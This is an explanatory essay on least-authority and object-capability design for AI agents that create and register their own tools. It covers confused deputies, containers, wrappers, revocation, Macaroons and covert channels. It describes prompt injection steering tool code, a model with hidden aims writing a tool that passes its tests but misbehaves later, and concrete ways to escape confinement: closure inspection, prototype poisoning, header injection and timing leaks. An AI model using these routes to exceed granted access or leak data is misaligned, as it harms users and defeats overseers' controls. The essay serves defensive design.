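# Least-authority design for AI agents that write and register their own tools

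## Agents that write their own tools, and what authority means

Least-authority design means building software so that each piece of code can reach only what its task requires. Operating-system researchers developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people had begun to share one computer. It has a new use in AI agents that write programs for their own later use, because those programs often run before anyone has read them.

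An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for the next step. The model alone produces only text, so to read or change anything else it calls tools, which are programs such as a web search, a file editor or a shell (the command line, from which a person could start any program on the machine). In most agents the developers fix the set of tools beforehand, but in the agents discussed here the model adds new ones. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026), which presents a system named TEAL, defines a tool of this kind as a named, callable program that the agent retains across tasks. Once the program works, the model can run it with a single action instead of writing out the procedure again. The program may also keep data between tasks, such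 as an index that it builds once and reuses.

Agents have written their own tools since 2023. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) recounts that Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, kept a growing library of executable skills, while LLMs as Tool Makers had one model write tools and another use them.

### From a gap to a registered tool

Alita, a general-purpose agent from 2025, writes and registers its own tools. It starts with a web-browsing component and a few modules for making tools. Given a task, it prompts the model to compare the task with a description of what the agent can already do. If something is missing, the model outlines a tool, searches the web for open-source code that might help, and writes a script and instructions for installing the libraries it needs. Alita then runs the script. If the result is as expected, it wraps the script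 in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and stores it in a registry, the list from which an agent finds and calls its tools. If the script fails, the model can revise it and try again.

Other agents build tools before any particular task needs them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two, FRIDAY and STELLA, which do this by setting themselves exercises or looking for useful resources. A registry can therefore hold programs that no user's request called for.

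*SEARL* (2026), a method for training agents that build tools, shows the code its agent uses to register a new tool. The developers supply a single creation tool, and the model fills in a name, a description, the arguments, the return value, the complete Python code and the inputs for a first run, which is limited to fifteen seconds by default. No field specifies which files or network addresses the new tool may reach. The system creates and first runs the tool in the same step, and filters out tools whose creation fails. It also stores a list of numbers representing the description's meaning with the tool.

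The tests in this cycle check whether a tool works. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) notes that evaluations of tool-making agents typically measure success on later tasks or whether each tool passes its own checks. A tool that formats a document correctly but also sends a copy to a stranger would pass both, so some researchers test self-written tools for safety separately.

Developers accept the risk because the tools help, at least with capable models. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that fixes reported problems in software projects and starts with only the shell. Its tools are script files. After every step, a short message prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would be useful. One script the model wrote replaces text in a file and prints a warning if the text is absent, whereas the standard command `sed` reports success even when it has changed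 nothing. The model wrote another script for one issue in one project, to display files in MARC, a format for library catalogues.

On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues, the agent solved 62% without tool creation and 76% with it. When the opening prompt encouraged tool creation but no reminders followed each step, it solved 64%. The gain from 62% to 76% amounts to only seven problems, and on the full set of 500 the same model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved less, from 70.6% to 75.4%. GPT-5-Nano, a weak model, fell from 44% to 14% with tool creation, often because it got stuck in a loop. The stronger models of 2025 gained the most, so the incentive to enable tool creation has probably grown since.

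Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when it finishes an issue, and Xia and colleagues left saving them to future work. Hermes Agent, a personal agent that appeared in February 2026 according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, keeps what it writes and stores its experience as "skills". *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes skills, which describe procedures, from tools, which are implementations the agent can call. The difference is small in Hermes, because a skill is a folder that can contain scripts for the agent to run. According to the guide from Nous Research, the developer, a new skill needs no registration and is live as soon as it is in the right folder. Agent-made skills share that folder with the ones that came with the product, and the agent can modify or delete any of them, according to Nous Research's *Skills System* page. In such a design, writing the file registers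 the skill, and there is no later step in which someone decides what the code may do.

### Why a list of permitted tools falls short

A common way to restrict an agent is to list the tools it may call, such as search and file editing but not email. This is reasonable when people wrote every tool on the list and know what each one does. It stops working once the list includes a shell or a tool that creates tools. SEARL's creation call is one entry on the list, but allowing it allows every Python program the model can write.

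A tool's name can also stay the same when its code changes. If an agent revises what "format_text" does without renaming it, an approval given to the old version still applies to the new one.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that tools which are safe individually can become dangerous together. A tool that summarises customer records and one that posts text to a website are each harmless enough alone, but an agent that passes the first tool's output to the second could publish customer information. TroVE, an earlier system, trims its toolbox periodically, and TEAL reruns its agent to decide which changes to keep, so the paper's claim that tool libraries only ever grow is too broad. But this pruning is meant to keep the library useful, and a tool with far more access than it needs can be useful enough to survive it.

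A limit that holds for such an agent has to describe what code can reach, whatever the code is called and whoever wrote it.

### Permission and authority

Suppose an agent writes a text formatter, a small program that tidies the spacing in a document, and runs it under a user's account. The formatter needs to read and write only one file, but it can delete every file the user can delete. Nobody chose to allow this. It happens because the operating system bases a program's permissions on the account it runs under, and that account owns the files.

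*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens only for certain visitors. A Unix program, for example, presents no credential when it asks to open a file. The request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

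Some of this excess comes from how programs receive their input. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself. Since the user might type any name, `cp` must be able to open any file the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` therefore needs access only to those two files, although on ordinary systems it still runs with all of the user's authority. The scripts that Live-SWE-agent's model wrote take file names as arguments, as `cp` does, so they need broad access to the file system unless someone changes how they receive their input.

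Now suppose the operating system does confine the formatter to its one document, but lets it send requests to a backup program that deletes old files when asked. The formatter has no permission to delete files, in the sense of operations that code may perform directly. It still has authority to delete old ones, because authority covers every effect code can cause, including through other programs. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this distinction with a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file.

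Authority is harder to work out than permission, because it depends on how the programs in between behave. An analyst who knows only the arrangement of permissions can conclude either that Bob will never get access to the file or that he might. A more precise answer requires knowing something about how Alice behaves. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined both notions formally, separating what a program can do now from what it may eventually be able to do. This distinction matters a good deal in a registry that keeps changing, because the formatter's authority can grow when the agent registers another tool that the formatter can call, even if nobody has changed the formatter or its permissions.

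The principle of least privilege answers this problem. Saltzer and Schroeder named it in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" could mean either permission or authority, and that the two readings differ enormously. "Least authority" specifies the second reading, which better reflects the harm a program can do. For the formatter, it means being able to read and write one document, with no access to a backup program that could do more on its behalf.

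Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with the rule that a program should start with no access and gain only what someone can justify. If the designer forgets to grant something the program needs, the program fails and people notice. When a program starts with full access, it keeps working even if the designer forgets to remove something, so the mistake can stay hidden for years. A formatter running under the user's account has this problem, and testing its formatting won't reveal the excess access.

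### The confused deputy

Ambient authority can give a program more access than it needs, and it also causes trouble when a program works for two parties at once. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The staff wanted the compiler to collect statistics in a file in that directory, so they gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

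One user supplied the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to write to the file. The operating system checked, found the licence and opened it, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

The compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and had no way to indicate which one a request relied on. Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. A new system call let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some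 programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy instead proposed giving the compiler capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and allow writing to it, so that users could pass on only access they already had.

Self-written tools can easily end up in the same position as the compiler in "The Confused Deputy". If several agents share a registry, a formatter written by one of them may run under an account with wide access and accept a file name from another agent that isn't allowed to open that file. The agent is also a deputy, because it acts for its user with the user's access while reading text that anyone may have written.

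### Containers, escape and misuse

Developers usually confine an agent's code in a container. Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices, and other programs must go through it to open a file or make a network connection. Normally, all the programs on a machine have access to the same files and network. A container is a group of running programs that the kernel restricts to a separate file tree and network setup, often with a cap on memory. The developer chooses what from the host machine appears inside, such as one project folder. Programs in a container share the host's kernel with everything else on the machine, whereas a virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware.

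A formatter inside such a container cannot delete the user's photographs, but it can still delete the project and use any password stored in the project folder. Every other tool the agent runs there can do the same, because the container only sets one boundary around all of them, and authority inside it is still ambient.

Some forms of isolation do not restrict what a tool can access. Alita gives each new tool its own Conda environment and does not use containers. The separate environments prevent version conflicts between tools' libraries, but they do not limit which files a tool can open.

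Two kinds of failure, escape and misuse, remain possible under any of these arrangements. An escape occurs when code causes an effect that the enforcement layer should have prevented. The enforcement layer is whatever compiler, runtime, kernel or gateway must work correctly for the limits to hold. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that attempts to break into many different systems had all succeeded, and that even systems built with security as a main objective had flaws that let programs bypass the restrictions. Misuse is harm done entirely within the authority someone granted. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a Solitaire game that searches the user's email and sells what it finds. The game needs little more than a window and the player's input, but it runs with all the user's authority, so it breaks no rule. The loss of Tymshare's billing file was also misuse, because the operating system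 applied its rules correctly.

The grant determines whether a given harm is a misuse of authority the tool already has or an escape from its limits. A formatter that runs under the user's account can delete the user's photographs by misusing its authority. If it runs in a container that holds only the project, it would have to escape the container to delete them. Narrower grants therefore turn many harms that were possible through misuse into harms that require a flaw in the enforcement layer. They cannot prevent harm that needs only the authority the task itself requires. For example, a formatter that is allowed to write to a document can also fill it with nonsense.

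A model may write a harmful tool for different reasons. It may make a mistake, such as writing a script that cleans up the wrong directory. It may follow injected text, which is instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or file and that the model treats as its user's. Alita reads web pages and other people's code while it drafts a tool, so a planted instruction could shape a program that stays in the registry long after the task ends. Or the model may pursue aims that its developers never intended, and write a tool that passes its test but does something extra on a later call.

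An enforcement layer checks which resources code requests, not why, so it treats a mistaken script, an outsider steering the model, and a model with its own aims alike. These cases differ in how likely they are to expose a flaw in the layer. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that errors which open an unwanted access path go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use does not try such paths. A mistaken script will seldom stumble on one, but an outsider or a model with its own aims has a reason to search for them.

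## How object capabilities limit a newly written tool

The formatter in the previous section could delete photographs because the operating system based its permissions on the account it ran under. In an object-capability system, code can instead affect something only through a reference it holds. A new tool with no references can compute and return an answer, but it cannot touch a file, a network connection or another tool. Whoever creates the tool decides which references to give it.

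The idea dates from *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), in which Dennis and Van Horn gave each computation a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for example read but not write. A program refers to a segment by the position of its entry in the list, so it cannot refer to a segment that has no entry.

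*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) restated the capability model for programming languages. An object consists of code and the references it holds. A reference identifies another object and permits its use. Objects affect each other only by sending messages along references, and a message can contain further references. A capability is a reference to anything except plain data. The definition excludes numbers and text because they convey only information, and anyone who can work out a number already has it.

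For this to hold, a language must prevent programs from forging references, which C++ allows by letting a program turn a number into a pointer. It must also forbid global variables that any code can change, because two objects can communicate through one without holding references to each other. Many languages don't meet these requirements, and the next section covers languages that do.

In a capability system, any program can create a new holder of limited authority as easily as it creates an object. An agent that writes ten tools in an afternoon needs something like this. Giving each tool its own user account, and listing on each file the accounts that may use it, would take more administration. Miller and colleagues point out that usually only an administrator can create accounts, and that someone has to update the lists as accounts come and go.

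### Four ways to obtain a reference

Miller lists every way in which one object, say a tool, can come to hold a reference to another, say a mail sender:

- Initial conditions: the tool already held the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: the tool created the mail sender, and at that moment it holds the only reference to it.
- Endowment: the tool's creator held a reference to the mail sender and built it into the tool.
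- Introduction: a third object that holds references to both sends the tool a message containing the one to the mail sender.

An introducer needs references to both the tool and the mail sender. If no reference connects two groups of objects, they stay disconnected permanently because no object can introduce them. Miller calls this "only connectivity begets connectivity".

A self-written tool begins as text, and a program called a loader turns the text into a running object. The loader takes the code and a table that gives a reference for each outside name the code uses:

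```
summary = loader.load(code, { folder, mailer })
```

For a loader to be safe, Miller requires that the new object start with nothing beyond the table and that the loader return the only reference to that object. Loaders commonly break the first condition by allowing what he calls magic names, which work even though they are not in the table. Python's `open` is one, since any Python code can use it to open files. Java fails similarly because some of its system classes provide authority and the loader's caller cannot withhold them.

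With a safe loader, one party can write a tool's code while another decides what the tool can access. In Miller's example, a customer buys a calculator program from a manufacturer she doesn't trust. She loads the code herself and supplies all its references, so the calculator has no connection it could use to send her figures to the manufacturer. Likewise, when an agent copies code from a stranger's web page, the stranger determines how the tool behaves but gives it no access. This works only for code that the agent loads itself. If the agent connects to a service that is already running, such as a remote MCP server, it cannot tell what other connections that service has.

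### Why new tools do not extend the agent's reach

Write refs(x) for the set of references that x holds. When an agent A creates a tool T, it can pass on only references it has, so at that moment

refs(T) ⊆ refs(A).

The tool may later write a tool of its own, and then the same reasoning applies one level down. To cover any number of tools, take the agent and everything it has created as one group, and count only the references that lead out of the group, to things that existed before the agent wrote its first tool. Now go through the events that could change this set:

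1. An object in the group discards a reference. The set shrinks or stays the same.
2. An object in the group creates another one. The newcomer's outward references are copies of ones its creator held.
3. One member of the group sends a message to another. Any outward reference in the message is again a copy.
4. An object outside the group sends a message in. This can add a reference that no member had.

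Only an introduction from outside can add to the outward references that the agent and its tools hold. Without one, the agent could write a thousand tools and the group would still hold only outward references that the agent held before it wrote the first.

Replies count as messages from outside, so the condition is stricter than it sounds. If the agent asks a folder object to open a file and the folder returns a file object, that is an introduction. A more useful bound therefore includes every object the agent could reach by following references: the objects it holds, the objects those hold, and so on. The folder can return only objects it can reach, so its replies stay within this larger set. The set grows only if someone outside it supplies a reference, as when the user gives the agent a second folder.

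The result applies to the agent's total access, so an agent that starts with access to the user's whole home directory can write tools that can access all of it too.

### A weekly summary

Suppose an agent holds three references. One is to a folder of reports that it can only read, another to a mail sender that writes to a single address, and the last to a fetcher that downloads pages from a single site. The agent writes a tool that summarises the week's reports, and endows it with the folder and the mail sender. The summary tool later writes a small tool of its own, which counts how many reports mention a given client, and endows it with the folder alone. The references then form this graph:

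```
agent    -> folder, mailer, fetcher, summary
summary  -> folder, mailer, counter
counter  -> folder
folder   -> the report files
mailer   -> a network connection
fetcher  -> a network connection
```

The summary tool can read every report and send text to the one address. It cannot change a report, because the folder object has no write operation. It also cannot download anything, because it has no reference to the fetcher, even if the agent uses the fetcher daily. If the model writes `fetcher` in the tool's code anyway, the result is an error. The summary tool cannot call the agent either, because the agent has a reference to the tool but not the reverse.

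The counter can read the reports and has no permission to send mail, but it returns its result to the summary tool. If the summary tool pastes whatever it gets into the weekly message, the counter has authority to send text to the message's address. If the summary tool accepts only a whole number below a thousand, the counter can convey about ten bits a week. The graph is the same in both cases, which differ only in a line or two of the summary tool's code.

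The summary tool also needs a loader to write the counter. The graph omits the loader because a safe one gives access to nothing outside. Withholding it to stop tools from writing tools would make new tools more awkward to write, but would not reduce what they can reach. Miller shows that a program can contain its own interpreter and use it to run new code, with only the references the program already has.

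The summary tool can gain authority after its creation. Suppose planted text in a report leads the model to call `summary.run(fetcher)`. This call is an introduction, meaning that it gives the summary tool a reference to the fetcher. The tool can store that reference and use it in every later run, perhaps to send parts of the reports to the site in the URLs it requests. The agent already held the fetcher, so its total authority is unchanged, but the reports are no longer separated from the web. Any argument in a call can grant authority, so a review of only what a tool received at creation will miss later grants.

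### Passing on less

A plain reference gives full and permanent use of an object. To pass on less, a program can use attenuation, which means creating a new object that holds the original and offers only part of what the original can do. The examples below use JavaScript notation and assume that the language hides a function's local variables from its callers.

If the agent's own folder allowed writing, it could give the summary tool this instead:

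```
function readOnly(folder) {
  return {
    list: () => folder.list(),
    read: (name) => folder.read(name)
  };
}
```

The tool receives an object with two operations. The variable `folder` stays inside that object, and the tool cannot extract it. This is safe as long as `read` returns text. If `read` returned a file object with its own `write` operation, the tool could change files despite the wrapper.

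A wrapper can also keep count:

```
function atMost(mailer, limit) {
  let sent = 0;
  return {
    send: (text) => {
      if (sent >= limit) throw new Error("limit reached");
      sent += 1;
      return mailer.send(text);
    }
  };
}
```

If the summary tool passes this object to tools it writes, they all share the same count, so writing more tools does not allow more mail to be sent. A spending limit works the same way but tracks the remaining budget. It must reject negative amounts, because otherwise a tool could raise its own budget by making a payment of minus fifty.

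Wrappers can also be stacked. The summary tool could add a one-message limit on top of the agent's five-message limit, without knowing that the agent's wrapper is there. Miller and Shapiro give this as a reason to write policies as ordinary objects. People who don't trust each other can each add a restriction, and the restrictions usually combine correctly. A mistake in a wrapper also harms only those who rely on it, whereas a mistake in the kernel can harm everyone.

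### Taking access back

Critics have often said that capabilities cannot be revoked. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell according to which delegation in such systems is trivial and "revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues concede part of this, since nobody can remove a reference from an object that holds it. But the agent need not give out the real reference in the first place. It can create a forwarding object with a switch, a pattern that Redell described in 1974:

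```
function revocable(mailer) {
  let enabled = true;
  return {
    proxy: {
      send: (text) => {
        if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked");
        return mailer.send(text);
      }
    },
    gate: { disable: () => { enabled = false; } }
  };
}
```

The agent gives `proxy` to the summary tool and keeps `gate`. After the agent calls `gate.disable()`, the summary tool still holds its reference, but the reference no longer works. This also disables the reference for every tool that received the proxy from the summary tool, so the agent does not have to identify them. Each call through the proxy takes an extra step. The capability-based operating systems KeyKOS and EROS avoid most of that extra work by caching where a chain of forwarders leads.

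The forwarder fails if the object behind it returns a reference to itself. Many mail libraries return the mail object from each call so that programmers can chain calls. With such a library, the summary tool would send one message through the forwarder, receive the real mail sender as the return value, and still have it after the agent had switched the forwarder off.

A membrane deals with this by wrapping everything that passes through it, in both directions. In this version, which follows Miller's, `forwarder` stands for a language feature that creates an object and hands the name and arguments of every call on it to the function in brackets:

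```
function membrane(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  function wrap(x) {
    if (isData(x)) return x;
    return forwarder((name, args) => {
      if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked");
      return wrap(x[name](...args.map((a) => wrap(a))));
    });
  }
  return { proxy: wrap(target),
           disable: () => { enabled = false; } };
}
```

A mail sender that returns itself now returns a wrapped copy, and one switch disables all the copies. The code also wraps arguments, because a tool could pass in an object of its own, which the mail sender could then use to reach the tool directly after revocation. Plain data passes through unwrapped, since revocation cannot make a tool lose text it has already read. Miller warns that his short version is not efficient enough for practical use. The version here also leaves thrown errors unwrapped. In JavaScript an error is an object, so a mail sender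 could get a reference past the membrane by throwing an error that contains it.

### Credentials that cross a network

Object-capability references exist inside one running system, so a tool that uses a mail service on another company's computers has to send that service a credential, usually a secret string such as an API key. Anyone who has the string can do everything it allows, and most services offer no quick way to make a weaker one.

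Macaroons are credentials that any holder can weaken. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built them from a standard function called HMAC, which takes a key and a message and returns a short code. Someone without the key cannot produce the right code for a message, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The service picks a secret root key K and an identifier, and computes

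s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

The macaroon consists of the identifier and s₀. To restrict it, the holder writes a condition, called a caveat, and uses the current code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = reports")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read").

The holder then passes on the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The recipient can add a third caveat, using s₂ as the key, but cannot remove the second without s₁. When a request arrives, the service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the code it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat, so adding a generous caveat does not loosen a strict one.

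An agent with a macaroon for a storage service could, without contacting the service, make a read-only copy of the macaroon that expires on Friday for the summary tool to use. The subset rule still applies, but cryptography enforces it instead of the language runtime.

A caveat can also require a statement from a third party, such as confirmation that a particular user is logged in elsewhere. Whoever adds the caveat chooses a fresh key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one that the third party can open, along with the condition to check, and one that the storage service can open. If the condition holds, the third party issues a second macaroon signed with the fresh key, and the client sends both macaroons to the storage service. The second macaroon may be valid for only a few seconds, so the third party can revoke access by no longer issuing new ones and letting the last one expire.

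One important weakness of macaroons compared with object references is that they are strings, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it, subject to its caveats. The summary tool, for example, could put its macaroon in the weekly email. Caveats that name a network address or an early expiry time make a stolen copy less useful. An agent's developers can also keep the macaroon inside a mail or storage object that the tool calls, so that neither the tool nor the model can access the string. Another drawback, according to Birgisson and colleagues, is that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key.

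Macaroons are also hard to adopt because, as Madden (2024) notes in *Macaroons*, they have no standard, and the library most people treat as one is "quirky, not widely liked". Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) nevertheless proposes a similar approach for agents, in which they request a token for each task, such as reading one quarter's reports for five minutes, and servers reject any call the token does not cover. The proposal leaves the token format open, listing as options Macaroons and Biscuit, which uses public-key signatures.

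### How far the bound holds

The graph gives a tool's permissions exactly: they are the objects it can use directly at a given moment. Its authority is harder to determine, and Miller compares several ways of estimating it. Working out what will actually happen is infeasible, since that depends on the behaviour of every program involved. Following all the arrows in the graph is easy and safe, but it treats every object as hostile and so rules out many harmless arrangements. Between these lies an analysis that follows the arrows but takes account of how a few well-understood objects behave:

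actual authority ⊆ bound from graph and known behaviour ⊆ bound from graph alone.

In the weekly-summary example, the arrows run from the summary tool to the mail sender and on to a network connection. Judging by the graph alone, the summary tool might reach any computer on the internet, because the mail sender could hand over its connection. Only the mail sender's code limits the tool to one address, so someone has to check that this code never returns the connection and that it handles text safely. If the mail sender copies the tool's subject line straight into the message header, a subject that contains a line break followed by "Bcc:" and another address will add a recipient. The tool could then email strangers even though it holds only the references the agent meant it to have.

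This is still much better than having to trust the tools. The mail sender may be fifty lines that people wrote and reviewed once, whereas the agent writes new tools all the time. If the runtime is sound, a reviewer who has checked the folder, the mail sender and the fetcher can determine the limits on what any future tool can do with them, without reading the tool.

Records of who holds permission to use an object can omit programs that are able to use it indirectly. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of every program with permission to use some object. A program that received a revocable forwarder to the object would not appear on the list, because it holds the forwarder and not the object. The more people limit access with wrappers like this, the less complete such a list becomes. An administrator who wants to know which tools can send mail would also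 have to trace who holds the wrappers.

### Tools that work together

Two tools may be able to do more together than either can alone. Suppose one tool holds the reports folder and another holds the fetcher. If neither has a reference to the other and they share no object that both can change, they cannot pass anything to each other by ordinary means. If they share even a scratch folder, the first can leave text there for the second to send out. The agent can also connect them by passing one tool's output to the other. It is safest to treat tools that can communicate as one tool with all their references. Their combined authority is still no more than the agent had, but it may be far more than anyone intended either tool to have. The section on harm within granted authority also covers combinations in which each step is allowed.

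Some systems add rights amplification, in which two references together open something that neither opens alone. The two are usually a sealed box and a matching unsealer. C2 Wiki's page *Protection In Programming Languages* credits Morris's 1973 paper of the same name with a particularly strong treatment of this. If one tool holds a sealed box containing a reference to the mail sender and another holds the unsealer, neither can send mail until the box and unsealer are brought together. If the graph includes an arrow from the box to its contents, following the arrows shows that the tools can send mail together, which adding up what each can do separately would miss.

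Critics have argued that capability systems cannot keep programs apart at all. Miller and colleagues quote Karger, who wrote of "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". They also quote a widely cited paper on Java security by Wallach and others, which objected that any two programs able to exchange references can share their capabilities without the system intervening. Miller and colleagues reply that this overlooks programs that have no way to exchange references. If an agent never gives a tool a path to the fetcher, it does not have to rely on other tools to deny that tool access. Karger also acknowledged that KeyKOS achieved confinement.

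Boebert raised a more specific objection in 1984. It concerns a system where a program cleared for secrets may read what an uncleared program writes, but may not pass information back. In Boebert's attack, the uncleared program has a capability to write to a public area of memory, and it stores that capability in the same area. The cleared program reads the capability from there and can then write secrets where the uncleared program can read them.

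The attack works if capabilities can travel wherever data can. KeyKOS, EROS and the programming language E keep the two separate, so they can let data cross between the levels while blocking references. Miller and Shapiro demonstrate this with two small functions that share a hidden variable. One sets the variable, the other reads it, and both handle only whole numbers. An agent could place these functions between a tool that downloads figures from the web and a tool that reads private reports. The web tool could then send figures to the private tool, but the private tool could send nothing back through the functions, and neither could use them to pass a reference.

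Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result is valid for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits. They attribute much of the dispute to the view that capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and give to anyone else. The objection about confinement is correct for capabilities that work this way, and Macaroons fit that description fairly well. A design that relies on references inside the agent's runtime and Macaroons outside it therefore has strong confinement only inside the runtime.

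### Channels outside the graph

These limits apply only to effects that travel along references. Miller and Shapiro state in a footnote that they leave out covert channels, which send information through something never meant to carry it. Lampson (1973) had already described the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and lists ways the program could leak that data to the program's owner.

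A program with memory can leak data simply by collecting it during one call and returning it when its owner calls later. Lampson concluded that a confined program must keep nothing between calls. Self-written tools that keep data between tasks break this rule by design. If such a tool serves two users, the second may receive the first user's data, even though no reference was transferred.

A program can also leak data with only permission to read files. If the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, the leaking program can signal a one by opening a file and a zero by closing it. A partner program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing and noting whether the attempt fails. The two programs use two more files to signal when a bit is ready and when it has been received. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes a similar method, in which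 one process fills a system-wide table and another checks whether it is full.

The hardest leak to stop is through the speed of the machine. One program can alternate between heavy computation and waiting, and another can detect the pattern by timing itself. The signal is noisy, but Lampson noted that suitable encoding can make it reliable, though perhaps very slow, as long as the first program has some effect on the system. In the weekly-summary example, a tool that reads reports could signal to a tool that holds the fetcher, even if no path in the graph connects them.

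Lampson proposed letting the customer fix everything the program could vary, including how much load it puts on the machine. The system would enforce this by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. He expected this to take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting the rate of the leak as a less demanding alternative. Lipner's 1975 reply, as summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, was that systems could close storage channels with little overhead. Closing timing channels would require each program to see a clock that depended only on its own activity, which he thought would slow systems unreasonably. An object-capability runtime can partly address this by treating the clock as one more reference and withholding it, but a tool with a fetcher can still get the time from a website.

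Covert channels carry bits, and in a system that keeps references separate from data, a tool cannot turn bits into a reference. Two colluding tools could therefore leak the contents of a report through timing, but could not transfer the ability to read the folder that way. Passwords, API keys and Macaroons can leak through a covert channel because they are data. A Macaroon's authentication code may be only 128 bits long, so a channel that carries one bit a second could deliver it in a little over two minutes.

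## Languages that enforce capabilities while a program runs

The summary tool in the previous section could not change a report because the variable `folder` was hidden inside a read-only wrapper. This protection works only if the language gives programs no other way to reach the folder, but most languages offer several.

A language that enforces capabilities must prevent programs from forging references and from sharing global variables that they can change. Preventing forgery requires memory safety, meaning that a program can use only memory belonging to objects it holds. Java ensures this in ordinary code but, as Mettler, Wagner and Close point out in *Joe-E* (2010), it also allows "native" methods, which can do anything. The language must also encapsulate objects, so that code holding a wrapper cannot reach what is inside. Finally, it must not offer built-in names that give any code powerful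 access, such as Python's `open`, which opens files.

Python fails on encapsulation. This is the read-only wrapper again, reduced to one operation:

```
def read_only(folder):
    def read(name):
        return folder.read(name)
    return read

view = read_only(reports)
view.__closure__[0].cell_contents.delete("march.txt")
```

The last line deletes a report. Python stores a function's hidden variables in an attribute of the function, which helps people who write debuggers, but any code that holds the function can read them. A tool seldom needs to do this, since it can call `open` directly. Developers can remove `open` from the names available to a tool, but the tool can often reach something equally powerful by following references between Python's built-in objects.

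JavaScript does hide such variables. Its main weakness is that programs in the same environment share their built-in objects and can change them:

```
let kept;
Array.prototype.push = function (item) {
  kept = item;
  this[this.length] = item;
  return this.length;
};
```

Programs use `push` to add an item to a list, and every list inherits it from one shared object, `Array.prototype`. If a tool replaces `push` there with its own version, any program that adds a folder to a list can also give the tool that folder. *Hardened JavaScript*, a recorded talk from Conffab, explains why the language allows this: programmers use the same freedom to add new features to older browsers, which has helped the web a great deal. A second problem is that browsers give every script access to powerful functions by name, such as `fetch`, which sends requests over the network.

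### From E to Hardened JavaScript

The language E was designed to follow the capability rules and checks them while a program runs. Mettler and colleagues wanted the same properties in a language that programmers already knew, since few new languages find many users. They made Joe-E, a subset of Java. A checker rejects source code that breaks Joe-E's rules, and the standard Java compiler accepts the rest. The next section covers checks like this one, which happen before a program runs. Joe-E's rules also show how many features of a normal language can leak a reference.

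Exceptions are one example. Suppose a program called Bob passes a private reference to a helper, and the helper throws an exception that contains the reference. If Bob does not catch the exception, Bob's caller receives both. Nothing in Bob's code reveals this leak. The membrane in the previous section had the same gap. Joe-E prevents the leak by requiring exceptions to be immutable, so they can carry only data.

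Joe-E also forbids code from continuing after a serious error such as running out of memory. Otherwise, a hostile caller could deliberately trigger such an error while an object is being updated and exploit the object's inconsistent state.

Immutability can enforce Lampson's rule that a confined program should remember nothing between calls. Mettler and colleagues describe an image decoder from an untrusted author. If the decoder is immutable, and takes in and returns only arrays of bytes, it cannot keep part of one picture and leak it into the next. The worst it can do to the rest of the program through this interface is decode a picture wrongly.

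Google developed Caja, a capability subset of JavaScript. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) presented it as a way for web pages to include active content from strangers, whereas most sites stripped out the scripts. According to *Google Caja*, an account by one of the developers, Miller's advocacy led directly to `Object.freeze`, the standard JavaScript function that makes an object unchangeable. The work continued outside Google as Secure ECMAScript and Hardened JavaScript.

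### Running a tool in Hardened JavaScript

Endo is an open-source project that maintains SES, a library that adds Hardened JavaScript to ordinary JavaScript engines. The wallet company MetaMask and the blockchain company Agoric use it to run plugins and contracts from third parties. The following code would run the summary tool, using the `readOnly` and `atMost` wrappers from the previous section:

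```
import 'ses';
lockdown();

const reports = harden(readOnly(folder));
const post = harden(atMost(mailer, 5));

const room = new Compartment({
  globals: { reports, post },
  __options__: true
});
harden(room.globalThis);
room.evaluate(code);
```

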